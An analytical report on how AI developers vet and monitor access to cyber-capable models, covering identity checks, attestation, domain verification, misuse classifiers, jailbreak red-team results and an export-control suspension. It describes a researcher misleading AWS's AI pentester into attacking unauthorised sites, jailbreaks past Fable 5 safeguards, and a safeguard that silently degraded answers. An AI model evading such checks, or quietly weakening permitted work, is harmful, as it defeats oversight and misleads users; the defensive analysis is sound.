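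The harm from these failures depends on what an approved account can do. In an internal test that OpenAI reported in August, models received requests for advanced offensive work, such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login. GPT‑5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of the requests from an ordinary account and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which required Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. On that measure, someone who cheated the checks would have gained almost nothing unless he got into Red.

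The test understates what Blue offers. According to OpenAI, Blue removes the system-level safeguards that screen cybersecurity requests to GPT‑5.6 Sol, which helps with tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and analysing malware. Both tasks are also useful to attackers. Still, the figures support letting software admit individuals to Blue long before it admits anyone to Red.

OpenAI set a similar limit. In late November, Blue reduced refusals on GPT‑6 Sol and GPT‑6 Luna, but the newer GPT‑6.2 Sol and GPT‑6.2 Astra kept their standard safeguards for Blue users. Individuals could not apply for Red, although some had it "as an exception". So OpenAI did not treat a passport and a security key as enough for higher-stakes access, and it used discretion in at least a few decisions about individuals.

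### The August verification error

On 19 August 2026, people who had passed verification began to report that their Daybreak Blue access had disappeared. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user wrote that they had completed verification on 11 August, and another that they had used the tier for more than a month. Several said they had received no warning. OpenAI replied in the thread that a "limited set of users" had lost access because of a technical issue and would need to verify again. It had emailed them instructions.

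Several people in the thread reported that the second check rejected them, and some said they could no longer start it after three attempts. One user said that support had confirmed the technical issue but could neither restore his earlier approval nor change the new result, which it called "definitive". People who got their access back had little reason to post, so the thread can't be used to estimate how common these failures were.

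OpenAI apologised on its help page and said the problem was its own error. It said it had fixed a technical issue in the verification process and then removed access from the affected accounts. It did not say what the issue was, how many people it affected, or whether any of them should have failed the first check, so outsiders can't tell how many of the people who lost access had qualified for it. The company also said it would judge the new applications by its current requirements, so a user who had rightly passed the first check could fail the second.

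A reviewer's mistake usually affects one applicant, but this fault affected a group of people at about the same time, including some who were actively using the tool. A developer could limit the damage by leaving existing approvals in place, perhaps with lower quotas, while users verify again. When OpenAI began requiring hardware keys, it gave the same users weeks to obtain them. An immediate cut-off makes more sense if the developer has reason to think the accounts are dangerous, and OpenAI did not suggest that it had such a reason.

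At the time, OpenAI allowed neither retries nor appeals. By late November an applicant could try again if the system offered another attempt, but support staff still couldn't override a decision or give details of the checks behind it. Letting staff correct errors would sacrifice some of the speed and consistency OpenAI wants from automation, and attackers would try to deceive them. Those drawbacks seem acceptable for a small number of disputed cases, especially when the developer has admitted a fault.

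### Privacy and people the checks exclude

An applicant for Daybreak Blue gives an outside company a copy of a government document, and the check links her legal name to an account full of security research. Some researchers publish under a pseudonym, occasionally because a company or government has threatened them over their findings. Advanced Account Security gives them some privacy in return by keeping their conversations out of OpenAI's training data, but it doesn't protect the copy of the document.

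Stored documents also attract thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that attackers who breached one of its outside support providers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' government IDs. A developer could reduce this risk by having the images deleted soon after the check. But it would then lose evidence that investigators might need if an approved user turned out to be an attacker, and Wybitul expects such records to be one of the main benefits of identity checks. A reasonable compromise would be to delete the images but keep the name, the result and enough of the document number to recognise a returning applicant.

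Some people can't take the check at all. As of 28 November, Daybreak was unavailable in some regions, and OpenAI told users there that it couldn't approve them under its current identity and eligibility requirements. FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* also reported that the company was tightening restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions. A region may be excluded because Persona can't check its documents reliably, which better document checks could fix, or because many attackers work there. Excluding a region because of its attackers is a judgement about a whole population, and it probably falls more heavily on honest researchers than on a state-backed group, which can use someone else's identity in a supported country.

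An automated identity check may exclude applicants whose documents have expired or show a former name, refugees whose papers the software doesn't recognise, and people whose faces it matches poorly. These cases are more relevant here than the 800 to 850 million people who, by a World Bank estimate, have no official proof of identity, because few of those people are likely to want Daybreak. The paid plan and the hardware key exclude others who can't afford them, although a key costs little compared with a professional's other equipment.

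Advanced Account Security isn't available for enterprise-managed accounts or for email addresses on a domain that a company has claimed. A researcher whose employer has claimed its domain therefore can't use her work account for the individual path. If her employer hasn't applied for Daybreak, she might use a personal account instead, and OpenAI would lose one of its more useful trust signals, a verified link to her workplace.

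OpenAI has a plausible reason for withholding details when it refuses someone, since an attacker who learned which feature of his document had failed would know what to fix. But this doesn't justify silence about every refusal. OpenAI already tells applicants if they are too young or in an unsupported region. Without helping forgers much, it could probably also tell applicants that a photo was too blurred to read or that a document had expired. Applicants with an innocent problem could then correct it, and fewer would use up their attempts by guessing.

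European law may require more than that. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the law allows such decisions under a contract or with the person's consent, they can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it, and OpenAI's reliance on Persona's result may be similar. It is debatable whether losing Daybreak Blue affects someone as seriously as being refused a loan. A freelance researcher who depends on it for paid work would have the strongest case.

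## Automated proofs about organisations, machines and permission to test

An identity check and a security key can't establish whether the researcher's laptop is infected, whether she still works for the company named on her application, or whether a website's owner has agreed to let her attack it. Software can look for evidence of these in the laptop's hardware, her employer's records and the website itself. The evidence is strongest for the laptop and weakest for the owner's consent, although consent matters most for the dangerous tiers.

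### What a device can prove

Malware on the researcher's laptop could send requests to a restricted model after she has signed in properly. A developer might therefore want to admit only laptops that run software it recognises. It can't rely on the operating system's own report, which could be false if the system is infected. Remote attestation uses a separate chip to certify what software the laptop is running. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, defined common terms for it in RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (2023).

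In a typical design, each piece of software measures the next one before running it as the laptop starts. The measurement is a hash, a short number computed from the code that changes if anyone alters the code. A security chip keeps a running value and adds each measurement to it:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

H is the hash function and ‖ joins two numbers end to end. The chip allows no other change to the value until the next restart, so malware that loads late can't erase the record of what loaded before it.

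When the researcher asks for access, the chip signs the final value. In RFC 9334's terms, the laptop is the attester and the signed report is its evidence. A verifier checks the signature and compares the report with reference values, the values that known good software should produce. It passes its findings to the relying party, here the AI developer, which decides whether to let the laptop in. The developer can set different rules for different tiers. For example, it might accept last month's operating system for Daybreak Blue but not for Daybreak Red.

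The verifier also has to check that the evidence is fresh. Otherwise a laptop infected on Tuesday could resend a good report saved on Monday. RFC 9334 describes three ways to prevent this. The verifier can send a random number for the chip to include in the signed report, the report can carry a time from a trusted clock, or a server can send many devices a new value at regular intervals and reject reports that contain an old one. These methods limit the report's age but don't guarantee that the laptop is still in the same state. A report that covers only startup will miss malware that breaks into a running program an hour later.

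The whole process relies on a hardware root of trust, which the verifier has to trust because no lower-level component can check it. Here, the root of trust is the chip and its signing key, which the manufacturer certifies as genuine. Researchers have broken the hardware protections behind several attestation systems, so a developer needs to be able to stop accepting a chip model at short notice and to decide how to treat honest customers who own one.

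*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI models in use, including ways to verify what a model's operator is running. Fifteen already had commercial technology behind them, but none was rated adequate against a highly capable state-level operator. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement, though a second rater scored seven of the mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. They concern companies that run models, not customers' laptops, but an attacker's laptop poses a similar problem because the person with a reason to fake the evidence also has physical control of the hardware.

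A "genuine" result means only that a known device started known software. Most attackers wouldn't need to fake one, because they could buy the same laptop, install every update and pass the check. Known software can also contain undiscovered flaws.

Honest security researchers might fail attestation, because many of them modify their operating systems or build their own tools, and their machines may not match any reference value. A developer that required attestation from every applicant could turn away many of the people it wants to help. The requirement makes more sense for organisations in the top tiers, which can give staff a separate, standard laptop for this work.

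### Where a request comes from

OpenAI uses a simpler check for GPT‑6 Cyber, a list of approved network addresses called an allowlist. It makes a stolen access key much less useful, because the thief also has to send requests through the customer's network.

OpenAI can't tell from an allowlist who is using the network. A whole office often shares one outbound address, and malware on an approved machine uses that address too. The group that gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April reportedly worked through a contractor's environment. If Anthropic had used an allowlist that included the contractor's addresses, the group would probably still have got in.

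The list also restricts only where requests come from, not which systems the customer attacks with the model's help. An approved customer could send every request from its own office and still attack someone else's server.

### Records that someone else keeps

A laptop can report on its own software, but evidence that the researcher still has her job must come from her employer's records. The US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War (DoW), is replacing a paper access form with automated checks of such records.

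An employee requests access to a system on DD Form 2875, the System Authorization Access Request. She fills in her details, a supervisor confirms that she needs the access, a security manager checks her clearance, and the system's owner approves the request. An administrator then creates the account. According to the *DoW ICAM Workflow Implementation Guide* (2026), from the Department of War's chief information officer, this process causes delays, poor data and problems for auditors. A completed form also describes the employee as she was when it was signed, and it does not change when she moves to another job.

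The chief information officer ordered the replacement on 19 December 2025, and the second version of the guide is dated 14 August 2026. Under the new rules, a request can start automatically when a new hire or a transfer appears in a personnel database. Software looks up the person's clearance, citizenship, training, current post and other attributes in the databases that hold the official records. For example, if her security training has expired, the software stops the request and shows the reason. If nothing stops the request, the software compares her attributes with conditions that the system's owner approved in advance.

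If she meets the conditions for low-risk access, the software creates the account without asking anyone. It sends requests for administrator rights, and any request it can't decide from the records, to a person such as her supervisor or the system's owner. If a security manager also has to review the request, they do so only after the supervisor has confirmed that she needs the access.

After creating the account, the software keeps monitoring the same databases. When someone leaves the department, it must disable her accounts within 24 hours of the official notice. A change of post should eventually trigger an automatic review of her access, but for now it may only alert a person.

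Automatic removal is probably the most useful part for an AI developer to copy. A Daybreak customer's administrators may forget to remove a colleague who has left, but with a link to the customer's staff directory, OpenAI could end her access the same day. *User Pillar*, a guide from the US National Security Agency, illustrates the benefit with an invented case in which an attacker tries a departed contractor's stolen login and fails because the contractor is no longer on the list. Automatic removal wouldn't have helped with the Mythos incident, because the contractor's worker reportedly still had the job.

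The department's way of sorting risks is a poor model, however. The guide classes a system as low-risk only if software can grant access to it without human approval, yet elsewhere warns that the absence of human approval doesn't by itself determine risk. The definition confuses how easily software can check a condition with how much harm a mistake would do. A database might confirm at once that an applicant works for a power company, but this wouldn't reduce the damage she could do with a tool for attacking power grids.

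The guide also provides no evidence that the new process is safer. The department aimed for 50% adoption across the systems in scope by the end of the second phase on 30 June 2026, and planned to finish by 30 September 2027. The guide came out six weeks after the June deadline but doesn't report whether the department met the target. The measures it sets for officials include the share of requests that software handles alone, the average time to create and remove accounts, and the share of accounts that no longer belong to an active user. None directly counts people who received access they should not have had, or people whom the software wrongly refused, so good results would mostly show that the process had become faster and tidier.

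Errors in the records could also spread. The guide recommends that a completed check give the employee a reusable attribute, which other applications can accept without repeating the check. This saves a lot of work, but a wrong attribute would give the employee access to every application that relies on it.

An AI developer faces a further difficulty because it doesn't employ its customers' staff. The defence department can check its own personnel database, but OpenAI would have to trust the customer's. A dishonest company could add anyone to its staff directory, and OpenAI would receive a correctly signed statement that the person worked there.

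Public registers are more independent but prove less. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll legally registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky. He then obtained a type of web certificate that requires checks on the company, and browsers displayed the company's name beside his site's address. The payments company Stripe is a different business, registered in another state. Every fact the certificate issuer checked was true, but a visitor could easily have thought the site belonged to the payments company. A register entry is a useful first test for Daybreak Red, but for the same reason it shows very little about what a firm does.

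### Permission over the target

As of 30 November 2026, OpenAI allowed customers to use Daybreak only on systems that they owned, operated or had explicit permission to test. Customers were responsible for following this rule, and OpenAI's overview of the programme described no automatic check of it. In August, The Next Web listed legal attestations among the programme's controls. These are promises by the customer rather than technical attestations. Software can confirm that someone signed such a promise, but the signature doesn't prove that a third party agreed to an attack.

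According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company has also trained the model itself to stay "within the scope that researchers set". This could prevent a common accident, in which a test of one server spreads to a neighbouring one. But it offers no protection if the scope includes a server the researcher has no right to attack.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud company, checks targets automatically. It sells an AI penetration tester called AWS Security Agent, which tests only domains that the customer has verified, according to AWS's *Enable an application domain for penetration testing*. To verify a public website, the customer can add an AWS-supplied value to the domain's entry in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address directory, or put a file containing a secret token on the web server. Security companies offer similar checks, such as the one described in Aikido's *Domain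 Verification*.

AWS also enforces the limit on the network. *AWS Security Agent で Cognito 認証を突破する*, a post by the Japanese technology company Classmethod, quotes AWS as explaining that the network blocks requests to addresses outside the target and a list of extra allowed addresses. Classmethod seems to have run into the block by accident, when the agent couldn't reach a login service missing from the list.

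*Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, reported that a researcher had misled the AWS agent's ownership check and got the agent to target websites he did not control. IANS recommends that organisations enforce scope and authorisation outside the model. That is sound advice, but an outside control can enforce only the scope it is given, so it still depends on a reliable check of the target.

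### The precedent of web certificates

Website owners have used a similar check for years, on a far larger scale. A web certificate links a site's name to a cryptographic key, so that a browser can tell whether it has reached the holder of that key. Organisations called certificate authorities issue the certificates. Most of them now follow, or at least offer, a protocol called ACME, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 8555 in 2019. It works as follows:

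1. Software on the web server creates an account key and registers it with the authority.
2. The software orders a certificate for a name, such as example.com.
3. The authority replies with a random token.
4. The software combines the token with a fingerprint of the account key. It publishes the result in a file at a fixed address on the site or, in hashed form, in the domain's DNS entry.
5. The authority looks up the result and checks that it matches.
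6. If it does, the software sends a signed request containing the site's public key, and the authority issues a certificate for that key and name.

The token is random, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The fingerprint ties the answer to one account, so a second applicant can't copy it and claim the domain. Since September 2025, industry rules have also required authorities to confirm the result from several places on the internet. This makes it harder for an attacker who can redirect traffic near one of those places to pass the check.

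Let's Encrypt, the non-profit authority that helped create ACME, wrote in December 2025 that it often issued ten million certificates a day, far more than human reviewers could handle. A certificate shows that whoever controlled the domain name at the time of the check also holds a particular key. A computer can test this directly, without judging anyone's character or plans. The web's experience is therefore good evidence that an automated check can work at scale, at least for a claim this narrow.

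Public logs help expose mistakes. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit certificates to logs that anyone can read, and the logs are built so that others can detect a deleted or altered entry. Chrome has required evidence of logging for new certificates since 2018. In 2015, Google used the logs to find a certificate for google.com that the authority Symantec had issued without Google's permission. But the logs only help if someone checks them. In September 2025, the internet company Cloudflare learned that Fina, a Croatian authority, had issued 12 unauthorised certificates for the address of one of Cloudflare's services, the first in February 2024.

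Certificates also expire quickly, which limits how long a mistake can last. Since 15 March 2026 a new certificate has been valid for at most 200 days, down from 398. The limit will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. Let's Encrypt's standard certificates last 90 days, and it also offers some that last about six days. Such short lifetimes are practical only because software renews the certificates.

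Even so, a software fault can affect many certificates at once. In 2020 Let's Encrypt found a bug in its checks that affected about three million. Industry rules required it to revoke them within days, and it revoked about 1.7 million by the deadline. It left more than a million in place for longer because revoking them would have disrupted sites that had not yet replaced them. OpenAI made the opposite choice in August when it cut off Daybreak Blue users before they could verify again, though an account with reduced refusals may be more dangerous than a faulty certificate.

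ACME was designed to check that an applicant controls a domain, not that the applicant is honest. A fraudster who registers a misleading domain controls it, so he is entitled to a certificate. The security firm PhishLabs found that 84% of phishing sites used certificates in the last quarter of 2020. Many visitors nevertheless took the browser's padlock icon as a sign that a site was trustworthy. Google reported that only 11% of participants in a 2021 study understood precisely what the icon meant, and Chrome replaced it in 2023.

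### From control to consent

The same misreading is possible in security testing. Pensar's *Verifying Domains*, documentation for another testing product, tells customers that verification proves they control a domain and "authorizes Pensar to perform security testing". The first claim is reasonable, but the second goes too far. A junior administrator may be able to put a file on her company's web server without having the authority to approve an attack on it, and so may someone who has already broken into the server.

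A customer who controls a domain name also may not control every machine behind it. When a customer verifies example.com, AWS accepts subdomains such as billing.example.com too. This is convenient for a company that runs all its own systems, but many companies hire an outside firm to run their billing, and that firm may not have agreed to a test.

Consultants often have permission to test a site but can't change it. The client can publish the verification token for them, which is better evidence of consent than the consultant's own statement. If the client can't do this, AWS lets the consultant open a support case and explain why they have permission. A person then has to assess the explanation, so some of the most common work in the field still needs human review.

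A bigger limitation is that AWS can enforce its check because it runs the attack itself, whereas OpenAI's customers can ask for a working exploit, copy it and run it where OpenAI controls neither the network nor the target. Much legitimate work also has no live target. The researcher from earlier might look for flaws in a copy of the web framework on her own laptop, where she would have no domain to verify. Proof of permission is therefore most useful for models that act directly on live systems, and much less useful for controlling an exploit that a model has already written.

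For live systems, a developer could ask for more than a token, such as a permit signed by the target's owner that names the tester, the systems, the allowed methods and an end date. Software could check the signature, block other targets and end access when the permit expired. The developer could also notify the owner's security team whenever someone used the permit, which would give the owner some of the benefit of a public log without telling attackers which companies were under test. If an agent ran the test, the permit could name its workload identity, a credential that belongs to a program rather than a person.

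The remaining difficulty would be establishing who in the owner's organisation may sign. For a large company, a developer could settle this once and reuse the answer for many tests, much as the defence department's system owners approve conditions in advance. A person would still have to make the first decision, but software could safely handle much of what followed.

| Proof | Claim it supports | Claim it is often mistaken for |
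|---|---|---|
| Device attestation | A genuine device started known software | The device is free of malware and its user is honest |
| Network allowlist | The request came through an address the customer listed | An approved employee sent it, or the target is permitted |
| Company register entry | A company with this name legally exists | The company does the work it describes |
| Staff directory record | The employer lists this person as current staff | The employer is honest and the person needs the access |
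| Legal attestation | The customer promised to follow the rules | The target's owner agreed to the test |
| Web certificate | Whoever controlled the domain at the time of the check holds this key | The site's owner is trustworthy |
| Domain check before a test | The customer can change the site or its DNS entry | Someone with authority over every affected system approved the attack |
| Signed permit from the owner | The holder of the owner's key approved a specific test | The signer had the authority to approve it |

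## Monitoring use in place of vetting users

Device checks, staff records and signed permits all describe a user before she starts work. A developer can instead let almost anyone in and monitor what they do with the model. Honest researchers then don't have to send anyone their passports, and having a genuine passport doesn't help an attacker.

In June 2026, Anthropic tried both approaches with the same underlying model. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, beginning with the members of Project Glasswing. Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block the model's most dangerous abilities in security and biology, and Mythos 5 has the relevant ones lifted.

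Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests of the model, describes 250 attempts to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits, with some of the browser's defences removed. Without safeguards, the model succeeded in 88.4% of them. Claude Opus 4.8, until then the company's most capable public model, succeeded in 8.8%.

### How the layers work together

Developers first train a model to decline dangerous requests, then use misuse classifiers to check each exchange in case the training fails. At launch, Fable 5's security classifiers used a probe, a small program that examines the numbers the model computes internally, to screen all traffic and pass anything suspicious to a separate language model. The two results together determined whether to block the exchange. Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of prohibited exchanges and on attacks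 generated by its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts on its own, because Anthropic saw those as the route to widespread abuse.

When a classifier blocked a request to Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice identifying which model had responded. An honest user who triggered a classifier by mistake therefore got a weaker answer rather than none. Customers using the programming interface got a refusal with a stated reason, unless they had set up the same fallback.

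A classifier that checks one exchange at a time can miss misuse that an attacker spreads over many. Account-level review looks for patterns across an account's conversations, often after they have ended. It uses more evidence but may come too late to prevent harm. If the review finds serious misuse, the developer can revoke access, though a ban is easy to evade without identity proofing.

The layers partly make up for each other's weaknesses. The classifiers slow attackers down, which gives the review more time to find them. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that it probably couldn't prevent all jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. It aimed to make the remaining ones take enough time and resources that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale.

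OpenAI monitors its vetted users too, and it made GPT‑6 Cyber check in with the company more often during high-risk work, as Johnson reported.

### Where to set the threshold

A classifier in effect estimates how likely a request is to be harmful, and the developer has to choose the point at which it blocks. Let p be the probability of harm, H the damage if the model answers a harmful request, and C the cost of blocking a legitimate one. Blocking does less damage on average when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which gives the rule:

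block if p > C / (C + H)

If missed misuse does 99 times as much damage as a wrongful block, the developer should block every request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. About 99 in 100 of the requests just above that line would be legitimate. Falling back to a weaker model harms legitimate users less than refusing outright, so it justifies a lower threshold. Closing an account harms them far more, so it needs much stronger evidence.

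Nobody can measure H precisely, but Anthropic evidently thought it was high. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company calls these requests a safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It went further in biology and chemistry, where it sent most requests to Opus 4.8, so biologists who wanted to use the new model in their own field got very little from the public version.

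Anthropic's figures don't show how often the classifiers were wrong. According to the launch post, the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, but this counts correct and mistaken blocks together. It is also an average over all users, most of whom never ask about exploits or viruses, so the share for a security researcher was probably far higher. In a separate test of harmless but sensitive questions, Fable 5 refused only 0.01% through the programming interface. Those questions covered 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy, so the result is weak evidence about everyday security work.

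A classifier's false-positive rate also depends on which blocks its developer counts as mistakes. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September but kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic reported that it had chosen a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, but that the model had fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Both claims can be true because Anthropic counted a block as a false positive only if the classifier wasn't intended to make it. It therefore didn't count harmless requests that were blocked because they fell within the margin.

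The harm from a wrongful block also depends on whether the user knows about it. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard against requests to help develop rival frontier models, and at first it weakened the model's answers without the user's knowledge. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A user who doesn't know that a safeguard has weakened an answer can't report the mistake, so the developer loses one of its best ways to find errors. According to Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Anthropic apologised within two days and made the safeguard visible. Flagged requests then fell back to an Opus model, as they did under the other safeguards.

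Fable 5's general release gives limited support for replacing vetting, because monitoring let Anthropic offer everyone only the capabilities that the classifiers didn't block. The classifiers blocked dual-use security work along with obvious attacks, since they had no better evidence of a user's purpose than the model did. Defenders who needed the blocked capabilities had to use Mythos 5, and Anthropic still vetted their employers before granting access. For less advanced work, the company recommended Opus 4.8 with approval through its Cyber Verification Program.

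### The tests behind the general release

Anthropic had to show that the safeguards would withstand deliberate attacks. It distinguished task-specific jailbreaks, which let someone complete one task, from universal ones, which unlock most or all hacking tasks. The company and outside testers attacked the safeguards using a set of realistic tasks. Older models such as Opus 4.6 could usually complete each of these tasks, so a failure was probably due to the safeguards rather than the model's lack of skill. The table lists the results Anthropic published at launch.

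| Tester | What they attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Completed 5% of short tasks, against 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7 |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two task-specific jailbreaks in about 100,000 attempts |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | No jailbreaks in 2,000 submissions |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A jailbreak for single questions within hours, and for some multistep work about two days later |
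| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | A jailbreak for one Firefox exploit and several for simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | No success on a ransomware task in about 20 hours |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | No task completed, but inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | No harmful single requests answered, with or without 30 known jailbreaks |

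Nobody found a universal jailbreak. When nobody tried to evade them, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs of a test in which models try to exploit flaws in the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. The flags came after an average of 27 turns, so the model had often done some work by then.

The bug bounty drew 100,000 attempts, but it was a limited test of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic estimated that the attempts represented about 1,000 hours of effort, but most of it went into attacking Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar but not identical to Fable 5's. Participants also couldn't automate their attacks through the programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block, limits that a determined criminal wouldn't face. The private competition targeted Fable 5 itself, but it was short and had few entrants.

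In the most worrying result, testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got past the safeguards for single questions in a few hours. They couldn't reliably get the model to complete a long task, but they were still working on their method when Anthropic released Fable 5. The institute cautioned that the time its testers took didn't show how the safeguards compared with those of other models, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

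Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and it planned to update them quickly if someone published a universal jailbreak. Several days is enough to discourage most criminals, but it is a short time for a state-backed group. The case for release therefore depended heavily on how soon Anthropic would notice a successful attack, which none of the tests in the table measured. Anthropic could have measured this by having testers use a working jailbreak from ordinary accounts and recording how long its reviewers took to find them.

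### The suspension of Fable 5

On Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became public, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop providing both models to foreign nationals anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees. According to the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a congressional letter to the department, it acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in what appeared to be a significant new use of export controls.

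The order didn't apply to Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. A developer can't follow a rule about who may use its model if it doesn't know who its users are. Vetting hadn't solved this, because Anthropic had approved organisations for Mythos 5 without checking the nationality of each employee who signed in.

Researchers at Amazon had prompted the order by finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They reported that their method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. According to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the order that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other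 countries of concern could deploy the models.

Anthropic objected to the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), writing that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't cause the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt essentially all new releases. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

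Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the finding down, but its argument is strong. If older public models can do the same thing, blocking Fable 5 denies an attacker almost nothing. The government might reply that a small gap can lead to a larger one, and that it couldn't wait to see whether this one would. But the public has little information for judging that reply. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

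The government began to ease the controls on 26 June, when it approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick attributed the decision to lift the controls to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach forbidden users. His letter also cited Anthropic's promises to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government, DW reported.

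The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. It blocked that specific technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the old safeguards were already good, and the change prevented little harm while inconveniencing ordinary programmers.

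Anthropic also promised to give government evaluators earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, and to supply staff and computing power for joint research. It didn't announce a way to check users' nationality, so a similar order could well have the same effect.

The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because nobody had agreed on how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic proposed scoring each one on four criteria:

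- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people can find or obtain it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score very low on the first criterion. Amazon, Microsoft and Google drafted the scheme with Anthropic, and it was still unfinished in June. A shared scale would also help with automated decisions, because a developer could write rules in advance for how its software responds at each level. For example, the software could tighten one classifier for a narrow jailbreak and switch off a whole capability for a universal one.

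### Monitoring when the developer can't keep the data

Account-level review requires a record of what users did, but customers with zero data retention don't want the developer to have one. Anthropic at first chose to keep the record. From 9 June, it kept prompts and outputs from Fable 5, Mythos 5 and comparable future models for 30 days, even for business customers that previously had zero data retention. According to its help page, nothing changed for consumers because Anthropic already kept their data.

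The company wanted the data to detect new jailbreaks and attacks that span many requests, and to find mistaken blocks. It promised not to train models on the data and to log every time an employee looked at it, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, had kept banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting the models under those terms. The regulation requires a firm to have a legal basis for letting a supplier store personal data, and the firm's contracts with its own clients may forbid it. Such firms also have valuable systems to protect, and a monitoring rule that excludes them makes those systems harder to defend.

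OpenAI and Anthropic each offered a solution within two weeks of each other. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) described OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August, when early customers were testing it. The system looks for signs of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without the underlying prompts or answers. The customer can keep the data on its own servers or let OpenAI store it under encryption keys the customer controls. By November, OpenAI required customers with zero data retention to set up the system before using GPT‑6 Cyber.

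Anthropic announced its version on 1 September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer keeps the activity data in its own cloud storage. The Stack noted that Anthropic's systems would still monitor it for misuse, such as an attempt to hack another company. The company had developed the system with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce it in phases from the autumn.

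The two systems differ in who gets the warning. OpenAI receives a signal, but Anthropic's system alerts the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads the alert, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The customer therefore needs staff to deal with the alerts. This works well when an employee misuses the model or someone steals an access key, because the customer wants to stop them too and can quickly check whether a suspicious test had permission. If the customer is the attacker, classifiers can still block dangerous requests as they arrive, but the alerts would go to the company misusing the model.

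OpenAI's signal avoids that problem, but someone at OpenAI who sees only that an account has triggered a warning may be unable to tell an attack from an authorised penetration test. She could ask the customer for the underlying records, but even an honest firm may have legal reasons to refuse, and a dishonest one could edit them before handing them over unless the system detects changes.

Both designs therefore work best with customers the developer already has reason to trust. Anthropic in effect acknowledged this when it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until the new system was ready, while others remained under the 30-day rule. Anthropic had introduced monitoring so that it could serve people it hadn't vetted, but how much it monitored customers now depended partly on who they were.

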